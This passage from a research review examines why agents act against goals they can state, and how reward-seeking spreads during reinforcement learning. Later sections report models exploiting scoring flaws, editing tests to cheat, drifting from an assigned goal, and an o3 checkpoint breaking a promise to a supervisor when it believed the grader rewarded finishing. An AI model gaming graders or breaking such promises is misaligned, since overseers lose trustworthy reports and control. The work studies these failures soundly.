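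More search could even lower scores. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained programs 625 simulations per move instead of 10 to 50, the median score fell by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. Using an exact simulator raised the score by only about 2 points. When they replaced the selective search with one that considered every move equally, performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. The wider search relied on cached values for moves the program rarely made, and those values were often wrong.

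This last result supports the view that poor knowledge can limit an agent however much it computes. It also shows that an accurate model isn't enough if the agent uses a bad cached value to judge where its plan ends. In a maze game with new layouts, searching with the exact simulator helped somewhat, but much less than training on those layouts would have.

### Language models that reason before answering

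Language models can also use extra computation when they answer, by writing out their reasoning first. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete without doing this. That length is doubling about half as fast as the length of software tasks that models complete with written reasoning, which has doubled every 182 days. The two measures use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Models are getting better at answering without it, and the extra computation improves their results further, unlike in most of the tasks that Hamrick's team studied.

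A larger model doesn't necessarily stop giving the intuitive answer. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on questions such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. On this question, a model with 7 billion parameters mostly gave the intuitive answer throughout its initial training, while a model with 32 billion eventually began switching between the intuitive and reasoned answers.

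Developers can also train a model on the products of longer reasoning, which is called distillation. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares training a model on another model's full reasoning with training it on the final answers alone. It also trains on a mix of the two and tests whether the resulting model can adjust how much it reasons to the difficulty of the question, which would be a learned form of arbitration.

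A model can store a method of deliberating in this way. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained search programs on board games and turned records of their searches into text. The text compared the chosen move with an alternative and followed the opponent's likely reply. A small language model trained on this text won 45% of its matches in games left out of its training, up from 15%, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. It answered without access to the search programs. The games contained no mathematics problems, so the model can't have gained those points by storing their answers. It may have learned a more general habit of comparing options.

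### Experts who plan further ahead

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that experts plan more than beginners, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people relied more on stored answers as they gained experience. Thirty people played five sessions of a game in which each player tries to get four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. The researchers fitted a model to each person's play. In the model, the player looks some way ahead and then judges the position by simple features, such as three pieces in a line.

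Over the five sessions, players planned further ahead and overlooked fewer features. Their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points. The study attributes 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, while the players' judgements of positions got slightly worse. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning further just by taking longer. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth and the quality of judgements both increased with experience.

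This seems to conflict with Sezener and colleagues' prediction that people plan fewer steps ahead as their cached values improve. Both could be right, as the example of the courier's dispatch program suggests. Better cached values make a long plan less worthwhile, but faster evaluation makes it more worthwhile. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose that experts recognise the important features more quickly and so can examine more positions in the same time. A rat pressing one lever faces the same situation every day, so its cached value can become almost exact, whereas a game with about 10¹⁶ possible positions keeps producing new ones, for which stored judgements are only approximate.

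But deeper planning doesn't always improve results. In a separate experiment, players with more time per move planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) notes that the game is relatively simple and that five sessions are few compared with a chess master's years of practice.

Some studies of chess have found that stronger players search more, while others have found no difference, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026). One proposal is that novices become experts by searching better, but that reaching grandmaster level depends on recognising patterns. Stronger players also seem better at deciding when to plan. In a large set of online games, players, especially stronger ones, spent longer on positions where planning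 was more useful.

### Experiments that would settle the question

The game-playing results are strong evidence that more computing power doesn't remove the need for stored answers in large tasks. They are weaker evidence about proxies in Sorg's sense, because these programs pursued the true objective throughout. Researchers could test the conjecture by repeating Sorg's search for the best guiding reward at several levels of computing power, on games like Hex whose size they can change.

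If limited computation is the only reason the best proxy has an advantage, that advantage should eventually disappear on a board of fixed size as computing power grows. If the reason is a poor model, the advantage should remain until the researchers give the program the exact rules. They could also enlarge the board each time they increase the computing power. If the advantage then stays about the same, faster computers won't remove the need for proxies as long as people keep using those computers for harder tasks.

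The researchers could also test whether a program's preferences outlast their usefulness. After training a program to connect its two sides of the board, they could reverse the goal so that connecting them loses, and give the program this new rule. They could then increase its search in steps, on a board small enough to search every line of play to the end. If the program stops trying to connect its sides as the search grows, its old preference was in the cached values and first guesses. If it still tries when the search covers the whole game, the preference must be part of the reward it is maximising, and more computing power won't remove it.

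## Do language-model agents act against goals they can state?

A language-model agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, and then reads what happened. Such agents are a useful test because researchers can separately measure what an agent reports, what its internal states encode and what it does. They can also save a situation and present it to the same model many times. They might ask whether a bridge is closed in one copy and let the model choose a road in another, so that the question doesn't affect the choice, as it could if they asked a human courier just before she chose.

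A correct answer in one copy shows that the model can work out the fact, but not that it did so when it chose the road in the other copy. Also, the objective is usually one the user wrote into the model's instructions rather than the agent's own.

Suppose the courier knows that the bridge is closed but takes the ring road. She may lack skill at combining facts and not realise that the closure affects her route. The junction may trigger a stored response. Or she may have a competing objective, such as lunch at the café beside the barrier. If someone tells her that her route is blocked and the city road is open, the lack of skill no longer matters. If the café moves to the high street, a courier who wants lunch there will go to the high street, while one with a stored response will still drive to the barrier.

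### Working out the best option and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma2 27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on a simple choice task. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could from a set of buttons, each of which paid random amounts around its own fixed average. A standard rule for such tasks, called UCB, gives every button a score. In a simple version, the score is

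average reward so far + √(1 / number of presses)

A button with an average reward of 0.5 over four presses scores 1.0. One that gave 0.3 on its only press scores 1.3 because the agent knows less about it, so an agent following the rule picks that one. An untried button has an infinite score, so the agent tries every button once before repeating any.

The researchers told the model to write out the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. Over 64 games, its reasoning was correct 87% of the time. In those cases it chose the best button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made a "greedy" choice, meaning it chose the highest-scoring button it had already tried even though an untried button had a higher score.

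The model seems to have had a stored tendency to repeat whatever had already been rewarded. A lack of skill at combining facts doesn't explain its choices well, because it had done the calculation and only had to pick the largest number. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button first, it did almost as well as the UCB rule. A version with 2 billion parameters had a cruder tendency. When its history contained many repetitions of one action, it chose that action again up to 96% of the time, even if another had given a higher reward.

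But greedy choices don't always conflict with the objective. The model was told to earn as much as possible in 50 presses, and the UCB rule is only one way to do that. In a version with 20 buttons, Gemma2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters lost less reward than the rule did, because the rule has to spend 20 presses trying every button. Some of what looks like a failure to act on knowledge may therefore be a reasonable shortcut.

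The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own written reasoning and choices. Both models earned more, and the share of buttons the smallest model tried in a ten-button game rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button, much like the bonus that helped Sorg's foraging bird, raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the evidence is indirect because they had measured that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train this way.

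Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, compared the gap with and without further training. Their version had three buttons, and they tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. When its reasoning was correct, it chose the right button 41.6% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from pressing at random. It reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps, less often than if it had guessed, so its main problem was working out the answer. After training to draft a plan before answering questions about scientific papers, it reasoned correctly in 16.5% of steps and acted on 50.3% of its correct conclusions. The training therefore helped somewhat, even though it was for a very different task, but the 41.6% and 50.3% figures each rest on only about 500 correct conclusions.

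### Knowing when to use a tool

An agent often has to decide whether it can answer from what it already knows or needs a tool, such as a weather service. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 1,076 such tasks. In one run, the researchers asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it use any. In another, they let it do the task and recorded which tools it used.

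The gap is the share of tasks in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that required tools, the gap was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons before acting. Both versions judged correctly about 97% of the time, so the gap shrank almost entirely because the reasoning version acted correctly more often.

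The table shows that this result doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. For each kind of task, it gives the share of tasks that a model judged correctly and the share of those correct judgements that the model acted on.

| Model | Tools needed: judged correctly | Acted on | Tools needed for part: judged correctly | Acted on | No tools needed: judged correctly | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
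| Qwen3-235B, standard | 97% | 55% | 4% | 7% | 8% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96% | 96% | 6% | 35% | 25% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 96% | 53% | 35% | 5% | 41% | 18% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 93% | 78% | 82% | 10% | 94% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 97% | 94% | 23% | 41% | 45% | 6% |

DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before acting, but it followed only about half of its correct judgements on tasks that required tools. When only part of a task required tools, GPT-5 usually identified the right ones but rarely used exactly those, a gap of 72.55 points. When a task required no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always used one anyway, even when it had correctly judged that it didn't need to.

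Li, Yue and colleagues attribute some of this overuse to a bias towards using whatever tools are available, which would be a stored response. But a wish to check the answer would produce the same behaviour, and the study can't separate the two explanations because it measures only how often judgement and action differ. Unnecessary tool use also did little harm to the user's objective, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks that required no tools. The comparison between the two Qwen models is uncertain evidence about reasoning, because the versions may also differ in their training.

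### Beliefs and preferences in a maze

An agent may make a bad move because it has a wrong belief about the situation, because it prefers the wrong outcome, or because it fails to act on a correct belief and a sensible preference. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They used GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues had tested in mazes, but this time the agent needed a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal.

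The researchers used probes to estimate the model's belief about its situation, as a probability for each possible state *s*. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each state, written *g*. For a move *a*, the belief-action gap is

maxₐ′ E[ g(T(s, a′)) ] − E[ g(T(s, a)) ]

where T(s, a) is the state that the move leads to and E is the average over the believed states. Suppose the courier is 90% sure that the bridge is closed. The ring road is worth 10 to her if it is open and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is 1, while the city road is worth 8. If she takes the ring road, her gap is 7. If she had been certain that the bridge was open, the same wasted trip would have had a gap of 0, because her only mistake would have been her belief.

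Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning didn't seem to help by making the model's representation of the maze more accurate. The probe placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning but only 60.8% afterwards. However, the model had usually chosen its move about halfway through its reasoning, so it may no longer have needed to represent its exact position by the end.

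The size of the gap depends on the inferred preferences, which predicted the model's moves poorly. They were right for 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If the inferred preferences are wrong, a gap can appear even when the agent does exactly what it prefers. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the inferred preferences fit better after reasoning.

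The model's own reports avoid this problem. In three cases where the agent tried to walk into a wall, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that the direction was blocked. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is, but Okcu and colleagues also tracked changes in the model's preferred move during reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with any of the model's six reports about its current situation becoming correct or incorrect. In 161 of the changes, the model went from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six reports stayed correct.

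Some of the errors the model made without reasoning look like stored responses. When it had to move at once, it chose very unevenly among the four directions and seemed to favour moving right. Reasoning often overrode this initial preference, much as people in Hardwick's experiment stopped pressing the old key once they had more time.

Once the model was reasoning, the text it had written strongly influenced its move. The researchers interrupted it and added a sentence claiming its second choice was correct. It switched to that choice every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. This counts against a fixed response that reasoning can't override. It also means a single mistaken sentence could make the agent move into a wall even though it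 can correctly report that the wall is there.

### The step between the facts and the action

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, come closest to isolating a lack of skill at combining facts. They tested 17 fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which reasons first. For each of 19,663 situations, they asked for the next action and, separately, for relevant facts, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had worked. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

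That alone doesn't show a failure to use knowledge, because the questions may have left out something important. A courier could correctly answer that the bridge is closed and still choose badly because she didn't know whether the city road was open, which none of the questions covered. The researchers therefore require that when several situations have the same correct answers, at least one action is right in all of them. Otherwise, even someone who knew every answer couldn't tell what to do.

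They built 1,200 test situations that meet this condition. In each, the agent has a list of four rules and must apply the first one whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. A history of events determines which conditions hold and also includes irrelevant facts, each of which suggests a plausible but wrong action.

JEV, a commercial system, answered the factual questions almost perfectly but chose the right action only 79.1% of the time. It always chose correctly when given a list of the facts instead of the history. Adding the relevant facts to the end of the history raised its score to 97.4%, while adding irrelevant ones lowered it to 75.1%. Adding JEV's own earlier answers worked nearly as well as adding the correct ones. JEV could therefore identify the facts and apply the rules, but had trouble doing both at once.

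A system called Clef failed for a different reason. It mostly acted on facts that were true but irrelevant to the rules, which is closer to a stored response triggered by a cue. When the researchers removed those facts from the history, Clef's accuracy rose by 33 points to 92.4%, while JEV's rose by less than 8 points.

In less artificial situations, the systems often lacked a plan for what to do next. One test used 644 situations from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. Giving JEV the location of everything and a record of what it had already done improved its choices by about 5 points. Giving it the next sub-goal, such as "take the object to the sink", improved them by 16.3 points. When JEV had to name the next sub-goal itself, it was right only 66.8% of the time. Many of its errors therefore weren't cases of identifying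 the right step and then choosing another, because it could have the final goal and the facts and still fail to identify that step. Supplying the sub-goal also does some of the planning for JEV, so the improvement shows that planning was the weak point but doesn't explain why.

The gap seems to persist in GPT-6.1. It chose correctly in 88.4% of the situations, and 85% of its errors came after it had answered every factual question correctly. In the three simulated environments, however, between 34% and 96% of these errors were actions just as good as the one the researchers had marked as correct. In the situations with ordered rules, most of GPT-6.1's mistakes came from misreading the history, and it always chose correctly when it had only the facts.

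A competing objective may explain some of GPT-6.1's other errors. When the right step in a customer-service task was to act, usually by making a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 instead wrote back to the customer 16.7% of the time. Four of the other systems did this 2.8% to 7% of the time. Li, Krishnan and Padman interpret this as a preference for caution. Many companies would want that caution, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake because it compares each choice with a successful earlier conversation.

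The researchers also changed the systems' policies. The systems read the new policies correctly but acted on them in only 22% to 72% of cases. This is the study's closest parallel to the courier's morning, since an agent takes in news and then behaves as though nothing had changed. A stored response is a natural explanation, though JEV's results show that trouble combining facts could also be the cause.

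### Keeping a temporary goal

An agent may also start out with the right goal and gradually lose it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in. As a step towards that goal, the agent first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It was then supposed to return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks.

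The researchers tested four models that are now old. The longer the models had pursued profit, the more of them failed to switch back properly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it sometimes failed to sell them. After 64 rounds, with emails and news articles urging it to pursue profit, the high-emission share of its portfolio averaged 72 percentage points higher than in runs without a profit phase or such pressure, even though its instructions explicitly told it to sell those stocks.

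At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. Models that had drifted more in their trading also tended to state a different goal, usually a mixture of profit and low emissions. Some that were pressured to pursue profit named profit alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always stated the original goal, even in the runs where it kept the wrong stocks. Its failure to sell them is therefore a clearer case of acting against a stated goal than GPT-4o mini's trading, where the stated goal had usually changed too.

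Arike and colleagues think the main cause is that models copy patterns from earlier in the conversation. When they erased the conversation after the profit phase but kept the portfolio unchanged, lengthening that phase no longer increased drift. In another test, they replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless text. The more of this text the conversation contained, the worse the agent did afterwards, as if it were copying the text.

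Erasing the conversation can't distinguish a stored response from a competing objective. If the agent had come to want profit for its own sake during the conversation, as Allport's sailor came to love the sea, erasing it would have removed that desire too. The test with meaningless text is more informative because nonsense contains no goal to adopt. The results suggest that repetition alone can disrupt later behaviour, but most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. A lack of skill may also have contributed to the drift. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out, possibly because Claude's written reasoning mentioned the main goal more usefully.

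### Exploiting a flaw in the scoring

In June 2025, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, reported that some recent language models had got high scores on its tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. When asked, the models said that this was not what the user wanted.

Poor skill at combining facts probably doesn't explain this behaviour, since the models had to understand the scoring well enough to exploit it and could recognise the conflict when someone pointed it out. They may have had a competing objective, such as getting a high score. Or training may have strengthened particular tricks that once earned reward, which the models then used without treating the score as a goal. They may also have thought about the user's wishes only when the question came up. Their answers show that they understood the user's objective, but they may never have shared it,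 just as the biologist understands genetic fitness without having it as a goal.

### Changing where the old action leads

Researchers could separate the three explanations by adapting the devaluation tests used with people and animals. After the profit phase of the investment task ended, they could make the agent's existing high-emission stocks unprofitable and, at the same time, make a different group of high-emission stocks profitable. They would clearly tell the agent about both changes.

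An agent that had returned to its main goal would sell the old stocks and buy low-emission ones. One that had adopted profit as an objective would move its money to the newly profitable group. One that was only repeating itself would keep buying the old stocks, although they now served neither goal. To check for a lack of skill, the researchers could rerun the same situation several times and tell the agent, in a short summary, that the profit phase was over and which stocks had high emissions. An agent that had only failed to put the facts together should then switch to low-emission stocks, while one that had adopted profit as an objective should not.

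The same approach would work for models that exploit flaws in scoring. The researchers could remove the flaw a model had learned to exploit and leave a different one that required new actions. If the model kept trying the old exploit, it would be showing a stored response, but if it looked for the new flaw while still saying that the user wouldn't want it to, it would be pursuing a competing objective.

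## Does broader training replace local heuristics with reasoning about the objective?

Here the objective is the selection criterion, which for the courier was the bonus scheme that paid for parcels delivered per hour. If an agency sends her to enough different cities, she may give up her rules about ring roads and work out each morning which round will earn the biggest bonus. She would then be acting on the criterion directly, as the argument from variety predicts. But her employer wants customers to order again, and might have preferred her old habits, because a courier who thinks only about the bonus will put off the farmhouse at the end of a long lane.

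Designers of AI systems face the same problem, because reward is only their proxy for what they want. If a language model replaces many rules of thumb with reasoning about its grader (the program or model that scores its answers), it comes closer to pursuing what training selects for, but not necessarily what its designers intended.

### Seeking reward and exploiting it

Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. People often confuse it with reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to show that either can occur without the other. A program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles instead of racing, which was a hack, but the program had no concept of reward and so can't have been seeking it. A language model seeks reward without hacking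 if it notices that it could fake a passing test but decides against it because a grader would probably catch the trick. It does both if it decides that the trick will work and uses it, and neither if it solves the problem without considering the grader.

Exploits like those METR reported are therefore weak evidence of reward-seeking. Good behaviour is also weak evidence against it, because a reward-seeker behaves well whenever it expects a competent grader to check. Meinke thinks current models generally seek reward, and expects them to behave badly when they believe the grader is absent or easy to fool.

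### How a strategy spreads during training

Suppose developers train a language model on coding tasks. In a share p of its attempts, the model reasons about what the grader will reward, and its average reward is x. In the rest, it relies on local heuristics, and its average reward is y. The average over all attempts is px + (1 − p)y, so the average for the first group is higher by (1 − p)(x − y).

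The simplest assumption is that each update changes a strategy's share in proportion to how common the strategy already is and how far it beats the average:

Δp = η p(1 − p)(x − y)

Here η is the learning rate. Biologists call this pattern replicator dynamics and use it to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. Growth is slow when almost every attempt uses the same strategy and fastest when the two strategies are equally common.

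Suppose the model reasons about the grader in one attempt in 1,000, its reward is 0.8 when it does and 0.6 when it doesn't, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first update raises the share of attempts that include this reasoning by only 0.00002. When the share reaches half, each update adds 0.005, or 250 times as much. Reaching half takes about 345 updates, but reaching 99% takes only another 230.

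*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this form for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check each answer. The change in an attempt's probability equals its current probability times a measure of its fitness, plus noise from the choice of tasks and the sampling of attempts. The fitness term includes what the model learns from attempts at other tasks, so a strategy that succeeds on one task can spread to another.

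The plain policy gradient can be much slower to spread a rare strategy. Suppose a single number sets the odds of using the strategy, as *c* did in the courier's equation. The average update to that number is ηp(1 − p)(x − y), and the share of attempts that use the strategy grows by about p(1 − p) times that update. The table gives the number of updates the strategy needs to reach half of all attempts, with the same rewards and learning rate as before.

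| Starting share | Replicator rule | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 5,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 345 | 51,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690 | 50 million |

A strategy that starts 1,000 times rarer takes twice as long to spread under the replicator rule and about 1,000 times as long under the plain policy gradient. Real training methods rescale rewards and adjust many parameters together, so neither column predicts how long real training would take. But the columns show how much the outcome can depend on what a model already tends to do when reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a similar model to study that starting point and describes the result as rich-get-richer dynamics.

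Large training runs at least give rare strategies a chance to occur. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning that generated more than 100 million attempts. A strategy that appears once in a million attempts would occur about 100 times in a run that size.

### Skill gap, learnability and transfer

So far we have held x and y fixed. In practice the local heuristics improve as the model uses them, and if they come to work as well as reasoning about the grader, that reasoning loses its advantage and stops becoming more common. The essay *Physics of RL* describes this competition with a simple mathematical model that uses three quantities.

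The *skill gap* is x − y, the extra reward the model gets when it reasons about reward. *Learnability* is how fast each skill improves with practice, and the model practises a skill only when it uses it. *Transfer* is how much an update in one training environment changes the model's behaviour in others. It applies separately to the skill of earning reward in a given way and to the tendency to choose that way.

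In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over local heuristics in two ways. It may start with an advantage that the heuristics improve too slowly to overcome, or it may start level with them and improve quickly enough to overtake them, even though the model rarely uses it at first.

Training in more environments can shift an agent from local heuristics toward reward-seeking if reward-seeking transfers well. A courier who has learned one city's back streets has to learn new ones in the next city, but she can ask what the bonus scheme pays for anywhere. Suppose that in one environment, the local heuristics catch up after reward-seeking has received only a hundredth of the reinforcement it needs to be used in half of all attempts. Suppose also that each other environment contributes a tenth as much reinforcement, and that local heuristics don't transfer at all. Then 991 environments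 provide enough reinforcement, because the total is 1 + 990 × 0.1, or 100 times what one environment provides.

If the model initially reasoned about reward a tenth as often, the plain policy gradient would need about ten times as much reinforcement, and so about 10,000 environments. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the number of environments needed also rises as this starting frequency falls, following a roughly straight line on a log-log plot.

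Those simulations used between 1 and 10,000 environments, which could differ from one another, and learning transferred more between similar ones. Variety favoured reward-seeking when reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. If the local skills transferred better, adding environments could work against reward-seeking. Breadth matters in this model because a general strategy gets practice in every environment, while each local strategy gets practice only where it applies. This differs from the argument from variety, in which breadth matters because it makes proxies fail.

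### What the model leaves out

*Physics of RL* lists its assumptions and calls some of them unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt either seeks reward or doesn't, and that a single number describes the model's tendency to seek reward in each environment. It also assumes that either approach can eventually earn full reward, that the effects of transfer add up, and that the model trains on all environments at once. Finally, it assumes that improving at one approach doesn't help with the other, although a model that reasons about its grader still needs to know how to write code. The essay notes that reward-seeking would be easier to learn if local skills helped reward-seekers but not the reverse.

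A reader objected that the model needs a penalty for reasoning about reward. If that reasoning only adds a step before using the same local skills, training should favour improving those skills and skipping the step. The essay sets aside penalties for long reasoning, but they could change the outcome. Suppose that reasoning about the grader lowers the reward by 0.05 because it makes answers longer. Once both approaches can solve the task, reward-seeking earns 0.05 less, and further training gradually removes it. Without the penalty, the two would earn the same and neither would displace the other. This is the effort view applied to reasoning about reward.

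The same reader pointed out that resource limits could also favour reward-seeking, because a single general skill may take less training and memory than thousands of local ones. If so, training should favour reward-seeking when tasks keep changing and local skills when tasks repeat.

Like reward-seeking, arithmetic works across many environments, as the reader observed, and so does trying to do what the user wants. Generality alone therefore isn't enough reason to expect training to favour reward-seeking. The equations compare reward-seeking only with local heuristics, so they don't show which general strategy training would favour. Reward-seeking and trying to do what the user wants earn the same reward if the grader always rewards what the user wants, but reward-seeking earns more if the grader makes mistakes. In that case, broader training helps designers only if it also removes those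 mistakes.

### Traits that spread with reward

Researchers can track how a trait spreads without dividing attempts into two kinds. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each answer a score *s* for how strongly it shows some trait. They write ω for the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

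ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

where both terms average over the answers the model gave before the update. The first term, called selection, is positive when the update makes answers with more of the trait more likely. The second, called transmission, covers changes in the score of the same answer. It can matter for traits inside the network but is zero for traits of the text itself, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

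This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which includes the replicator rule as a special case. Let *s* be 1 for attempts that involve reasoning about the grader and 0 for the others, and suppose each update multiplies an attempt's probability by 1 plus η times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The selection term is then exactly ηp(1 − p)(x − y).

A trait can spread this way even if the grader never checks for it, as long as it tends to accompany reward. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints, measuring how much more often they chose a wrong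 answer when the hint suggested it. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

That counts against the claim that training corrects any proxy that fails often enough. In one of those runs, the hint was wrong on about half of 1,600 questions, yet the model still learned to copy it. A likely reason is that such a small model had trouble with the arithmetic, so copying earned more reward than the alternatives it tried. Training can replace a failing proxy only if the agent sometimes does something better. The runs were also short, at 100 updates each, and a larger model that could do the arithmetic might have learned to ignore the hints.

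The Price equation matched the measured changes closely, but this doesn't mean it can forecast them. The equation follows from its definitions, and the researchers needed the updated model to estimate ω, so it accounts for a change after the fact. A forecast would also need a theory of why the trait and the reward are correlated.

Researchers from four organisations have begun work on such a theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers report that they verified it across several training pipelines. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and the researchers want measurements to compare and test those arguments.

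### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of this shows that real training produces reward-seekers. That is hard to establish by observing a model, because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to help its users behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing the model's beliefs about the grader. If the model is seeking reward, its behaviour should change to match.

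The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, graders reward double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate a described behavior. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used double quotation marks.

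The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the model's instructions, but the model might have disbelieved the statement or recognised that it was being tested. They included a second party because a model that learns only what the grader likes might conclude that users like it too, and models in early trials did draw similar conclusions.

For a feature *f*, the grader gap is

R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

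where R is how often the model's output shows the feature. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further, the researchers usually compare log-odds, ln[R / (1 − R)], instead of the rates themselves.

The researchers applied the method to four saved checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 altered copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between other pairs changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving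 promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main tests.

The promise test has more serious stakes than the one about quotation marks. The model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to complete its task. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that leadership wants honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

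| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before seeing any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on who it thought was rewarding it. In one example, the model recalled in its written reasoning that leadership treats every broken promise as a failure, but then predicted that it would lose the grader's approval if it failed the tests, and broke the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. This resembles the courier's case, because the model could state what its developers wanted while acting on something else. But the objective it failed to serve was the developers',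 and there is no evidence that the model ever held that objective itself.

### Can the test recognise a reward-seeker?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test using short Python tasks identified the right party for all three. The other three tests did so for the grader and leadership versions, but on these the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its preference less well, and that the original model already favoured the grader.

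A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one coding feature on short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster.

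The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a stored trick for cheating can't explain why the models also adopted the grader's supposed taste in code. Training seems to have made them more generally inclined to please the grader, even though it was fairly narrow, consisting of coding tasks with automatic tests. In the terms of *Physics of RL*, a large skill gap might have been enough without much variety, because cheating earned so much reward.

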